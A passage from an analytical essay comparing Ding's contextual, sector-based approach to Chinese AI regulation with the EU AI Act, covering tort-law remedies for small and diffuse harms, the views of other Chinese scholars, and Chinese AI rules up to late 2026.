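Ding advises China not to "simply" copy the EU, which leaves room to borrow parts of the AI Act. He accepts the Act's attention to risk and its division of risks into two kinds, but rejects ranking every use on one scale and placing general duties on models.

The EU also had reasons for a single law that China does not share. Xu and Zhang explain that the Commission considered separate rules for each sector. A single law promised to stop member states from splitting the market with 27 different sets of rules, and negotiating a law for each industry would have taken enormous effort. China is a unitary state and can regulate one industry quickly. It could therefore do without a uniform law even if the Act suited Europe perfectly, so Ding's advice does not depend on all his criticisms being right.

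A unitary state can still have fragmented regulation. Xu and Zhang list five Chinese bodies that share responsibility for AI, and complain that these bodies compete for control of some matters and pass responsibility for others to one another. Regulation by sector would rely on the same bodies.

### Contextual regulation

Regulators who followed Ding's contextual approach would ask which law already governs the people involved and how AI changes the relationships between them. Road traffic law, for example, already covers drivers, vehicles and insurance. In August 2026, Chinese lawmakers began reviewing an amendment that would add a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026). The draft covers when such vehicles may use public roads, how to handle traffic violations and how to arrange insurance. A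 general AI law could offer little useful guidance on these matters.

Xu and Zhang, citing Ding, object that the AI Act's ban on systems that influence people subconsciously could, on a strict reading, cover personalised recommendations in an ordinary shopping app. But the ban applies only if a system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Most shopping recommendations would not meet that test. The example shows why context matters, but the Act already accounts for it here.

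### The same score at a lender and a welfare office

Ding also wants the law to treat market actors and public authorities separately. Suppose a company sells software that scores people's financial reliability. A private lender uses the score to decide who gets a loan, and a welfare office uses it to decide who gets emergency aid. Each receives 50,000 applications a year, of which the software wrongly rejects 2%, or 1,000.

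The AI Act treats the two uses almost alike. Annex III lists both, so the software's provider has the same duties in each case. The lender and the office must both assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system. The main difference is that the office, as a public authority, must also register its use in an EU database.

The following case for separating the lender from the welfare office is a reconstruction, not Ding's own reasoning. When the lender wrongly rejects a borrower, the borrower can try another lender, and the first one loses a good customer. If it would have earned 500 yuan on each loan, its 1,000 mistakes a year cost it 500,000 yuan. The welfare office saves money whenever it wrongly refuses aid, and the applicant has nowhere else to go. The applicant may also have a legal right to the aid, whereas nobody has a right to a loan. If a court orders compensation,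 the lender's owners pay for its mistakes, but taxpayers pay for the office's. The prospect of damages therefore deters the office less, so there is more reason to make it test the software, give reasons and offer an appeal from the start.

The argument is weaker if many lenders use the same software, because if one wrongly rejects a person, the others probably will too. A lender may also never notice its mistakes, since it cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid. The line between public and private is also hard to draw. If the welfare office hired a company to make its decisions, applicants would depend on those decisions just as much, so Ding's scheme would need a rule for such companies, as the AI Act has.

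### Tort law and small harms

For market actors, Ding relies mainly on tort law after harm has occurred. A plaintiff normally has to prove damage, fault and a causal link. In *个人信息权益侵权法保护的动态体系论* ("A Dynamic-System Theory of Tort Protection for Personal Information"), Mo Yangshen (2024) argued that traditional tort law does not deal well with the problems that personal-data cases raise on all three points. Infringements of fundamental rights may not count as damage in tort, as Li points out in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*.

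Small harms are hard to deter through lawsuits because hardly anyone sues over them. Suppose an error in the lender's software adds 60 yuan of interest to each of 200,000 loans. The borrowers lose 12 million yuan in total, but few will spend 2,000 yuan on a lawsuit to recover 60. If 1% of them sue and win, the lender pays 120,000 yuan. If correcting the error costs 1 million yuan, the lender saves money by not correcting it.

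Other harms are hard to trace. Suppose a different fault raises the lender's refusal rate from 10% to 12% among 100,000 applicants. The lender refuses 12,000 people, and a sound program would have refused 10,000 of them anyway, so the chance that the fault caused any one person's refusal is one in six. A court that requires each person to show that the fault probably caused the refusal will dismiss every claim, including the 2,000 that are justified.

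Ding (2025) addressed this kind of problem in *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* ("From the Internet and Personal Information to AI"), an article in *The Jurist* (法学家). He argued that traditional tort law had developed around deliberate harm on a small scale, while digital torts can consist of tiny harms to very many people, or of creating a risk. He proposed three changes:

- from judging subjective fault and causation to allocating responsibility;
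- from compensating for losses to reasonable deterrence;
- from individual remedies to protecting the welfare of groups.

Ding thinks the tort provisions of China's Civil Code already contain both traditional and modern tort law, so courts could develop the modern part. He expects objections to giving tort law a public function, but believes they can all be answered.

His changes could work in both of the lender's cases, though he does not give these calculations. To deter the lender from overcharging, a court could increase each award to make up for the victims who do not sue:

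award per claimant = loss per victim ÷ share of victims who sue

If each victim lost 60 yuan and 1% of them sued, each claimant would receive 6,000 yuan. The lender would pay 12 million yuan in total, which would give it good reason to correct the error. But awards that large would attract more claimants, so the court would have to keep adjusting the figure. A single action on behalf of all the borrowers would avoid this problem.

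For the refusals, a court could award each of the 12,000 people one-sixth of the loss that a wrongful refusal causes. The lender would then pay for all the harm it did, even though nobody knows which 2,000 people it wrongly refused. Those 2,000 would each get too little, and the other 10,000 would be paid for a loss they didn't suffer. Ding's emphasis on group welfare makes this easier to defend than traditional tort law does.

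This largely answers the objection in principle. But a rejected applicant knows only about their own refusal. The one-in-six figure depends on records of all the applicants and a comparison with a sound program, and the lender or the software's provider would hold most of that information. A court can't order them to hand over logs they never kept. Ding's version of tort law therefore needs record-keeping rules that apply before anyone is harmed, much like the AI Act's requirements for documentation and logs. Sector laws could impose such rules on lenders, but for providers he would mostly rely on self-regulation.

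China's Personal Information Protection Law already lets prosecutors sue when unlawful data handling harms many people. On 6 November 2026 lawmakers also adopted a law on procuratorial public-interest litigation, in which prosecutors sue on the public's behalf, as People's Daily reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Prosecutors could act for the 200,000 borrowers without waiting for each to sue, but someone would still have to discover the overcharging.

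Chinese courts have not moved far in Ding's direction. Legal 500 describes the country's first case on AI "hallucination" (a model presenting something false as fact). The Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, and that liability still depends on fault. It expected providers to take reasonable technical measures to improve accuracy, correct errors and tell users about the technology's limits. The ruling gives providers some definite duties but keeps the inquiry into fault that Ding wants to move away from.

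In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* ("Tort Liability for False Personal Information Generated by AI"), Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) proposes a smaller change. Courts would presume fault when the defendant is a processor of personal information, and otherwise apply the ordinary fault rule. This would help many claimants, but not with causation, which Zhu identifies as the hardest element to prove.

Compensation also works better for some harms than for others. The lender can repay 60 yuan with interest, but money cannot undo an injury from a faulty medical device. Ding would still regulate such a device as a product, so his approach is weakest where serious harm is possible and no sector law requires testing before use.

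### Ding among Chinese scholars

Ding seems open to a general AI law eventually. Xu and Zhang, citing another of his 2024 articles, *全球比较下的我国人工智能立法* ("China's AI Legislation in Global Comparison"), report that he wants laws for particular fields and contexts first and would consider a unified law later. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended the same sequence in a 2026 Legal Daily interview, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* ("China Proposes Faster Legislation for the Healthy Development of AI"). Zhi thought a general law should wait until lawmakers understood the technology, its uses and the existing rules well enough.

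Zhou Hanhua, also of the Academy, holds a similar view. In *论我国人工智能立法的定位* ("The Positioning of China's AI Legislation"), Zhou (2024) recommended small, flexible steps, because a bad one-size-fits-all law would be hard to reverse.

Xu and Zhang would borrow more from the EU. They want a national AI regulator and regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials that let companies test products with some protection from penalties. They also want Chinese AI law to cover activities abroad that affect Chinese interests, although they criticise the EU for extending its law too far.

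Xu and Zhang are closer to Ding on risk tiers, and reject the EU's fixed categories in much the same terms. But they would keep tiers and adjust them according to factors such as how many people a system reaches, how mature the technology is, and how likely and severe the harm is. Self-driving cars might start as high-risk and move down as the technology and the roads improve. This answers the objection that tiers are rigid without giving up a general law, though companies would find it harder to predict their duties. Xu and Zhang also warn that self-regulation can let companies steer the rules in their own interest, and suggest independent audits. Their warning applies to Ding's plan for providers as well as to the EU.

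Lin Huanmin is more sceptical of risk management itself. In *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The Basic Path of AI Legislation"), published in *China Legal Science*, Lin (2024) objected that risks are hard to assess and classify and that managing them allows damage to happen. The second objection also counts against Ding, since tort law usually applies only after damage has occurred. Lin still wanted an AI law that would give researchers freedom within ethical limits, create new rights for people affected by AI, and use sandboxes and other experiments to adjust the rules. New rights could help fill the gap Li sees in tort law, because a person could enforce a right to an explanation, for example, without proving a loss.

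The academics who have drafted full AI laws are further from Ding. Stanford University's DigiChina project was analysing an expert draft by August 2023, in *Forum* (2023). Legal 500 describes two current proposals. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated regulator, require licences for high-risk activities and set separate duties for foundation models, which are broadly what the AI Act calls general-purpose models. The other proposal, from scholars at China University of Political Science and Law, also grades risk, with stricter rules for advanced systems and more detailed liability rules. Both would put more legal duties on developers than Ding wants.

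Some supporters of a general law want a fairly modest one. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued for a law modelled on the "general part" of a civil code, the opening section that contains its common rules. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"), Zhang (2024) wanted the law to promote development and the system to grow in stages. In *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* ("Choosing a Model for China's AI Legislation"), Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024) sought a middle way, with a basic law and separate branches for promoting industry and setting technical standards. Either approach could work alongside the sector rules that Ding prefers.

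China has reasons to pass a general AI law even if it does not copy the EU's tiers. Wang Yi (2026), in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Trustworthiness as the Aim of AI Legislation"), argues that China's scattered rules leave some matters uncovered and regulate others twice. AI agents may be an example. Legal 500 notes that China has no binding rules specifically for them, and considers the existing mix of rules poorly suited to deciding who is liable when users lose control of one. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy document on agents rather than binding rules.

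### Chinese law to late 2026

China has mostly regulated AI through separate rules for particular technologies and services. This approach is similar to what Ding advises, but it began with recommendation algorithms in 2022, before his article, so the similarity is not evidence that he influenced it. In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang (2026) describes the approach as a series of responses to concrete problems, with each rule building on earlier ones.

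The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the Chinese public and leave out research that the public can't use. They focus on services more than on the underlying models, as Ding would. But they require providers to use lawful training data, prevent discriminatory or unlawful content and handle complaints. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register with the authorities and, in some cases, pass a security assessment before launch. The Chinese government may regard these services as a matter of national security, which would fit Ding's exception, but the duties on discrimination and complaints fit it much less well.

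The 2026 rules on human-like AI services differ from Ding's advice in a similar way. Roeingh explains in *Love, Simulated* (2026) that they cover services that imitate a person and offer sustained emotional interaction, but not customer service or work assistants. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence or offer virtual partners to minors, and must remind users to take a break after two hours. They need a security assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The AI Act's high-risk tier has no threshold based on the number of people affected.

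These rules are good evidence for contextual regulation. Roeingh argues that the AI Act largely misses the danger of emotional dependence, because its ban on manipulation requires significant harm and most companion services run on models below the compute threshold. In September 2026 the Commission proposed separate rules for AI companions and chatbots that minors can use, so the EU is also adding a law for this context.

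But a narrow rule can still have broad effects. When the Chinese measures took effect on 15 July 2026, Alibaba immediately closed the companion service in its Qianwen app. ByteDance gave users of Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users, three months to move their data to another of its apps. Roeingh also finds the term "sustained emotional interaction" vague, so providers have had to decide for themselves which services the rules cover. And the rules place duties on private companies before anyone is harmed, whereas Ding would deal with market risks mainly after harm occurs.

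Other recent rules apply across sectors. A 2025 amendment added Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, which requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision, but creates no detailed duties for companies. The ethics-review measures that took effect in March 2026 apply a form of risk grading that starts with developers. They require organisations that develop AI to set up ethics committees, and they send three high-risk categories of research and development to outside experts. One category is highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk.

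Plans for a general AI law have changed repeatedly. Xu and Zhang report that the State Council, China's central government, listed a draft in its 2023 legislative plan, the national legislature left it out of its five-year plan that September, and the State Council listed it again in 2024. The State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, along with rules for important contexts of use. The legislature's 2026 plan is more cautious. It provides for research and drafting by the responsible bodies but sets no date for any review.

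In November 2026 Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation") that China still had no national law specifically on AI but would speed up work on one. A short law with common rules, supplemented by separate sector laws, would be compatible with much of Ding's advice, especially if he accepts a unified law at a later stage, but a law closer to the two academic drafts would not be.
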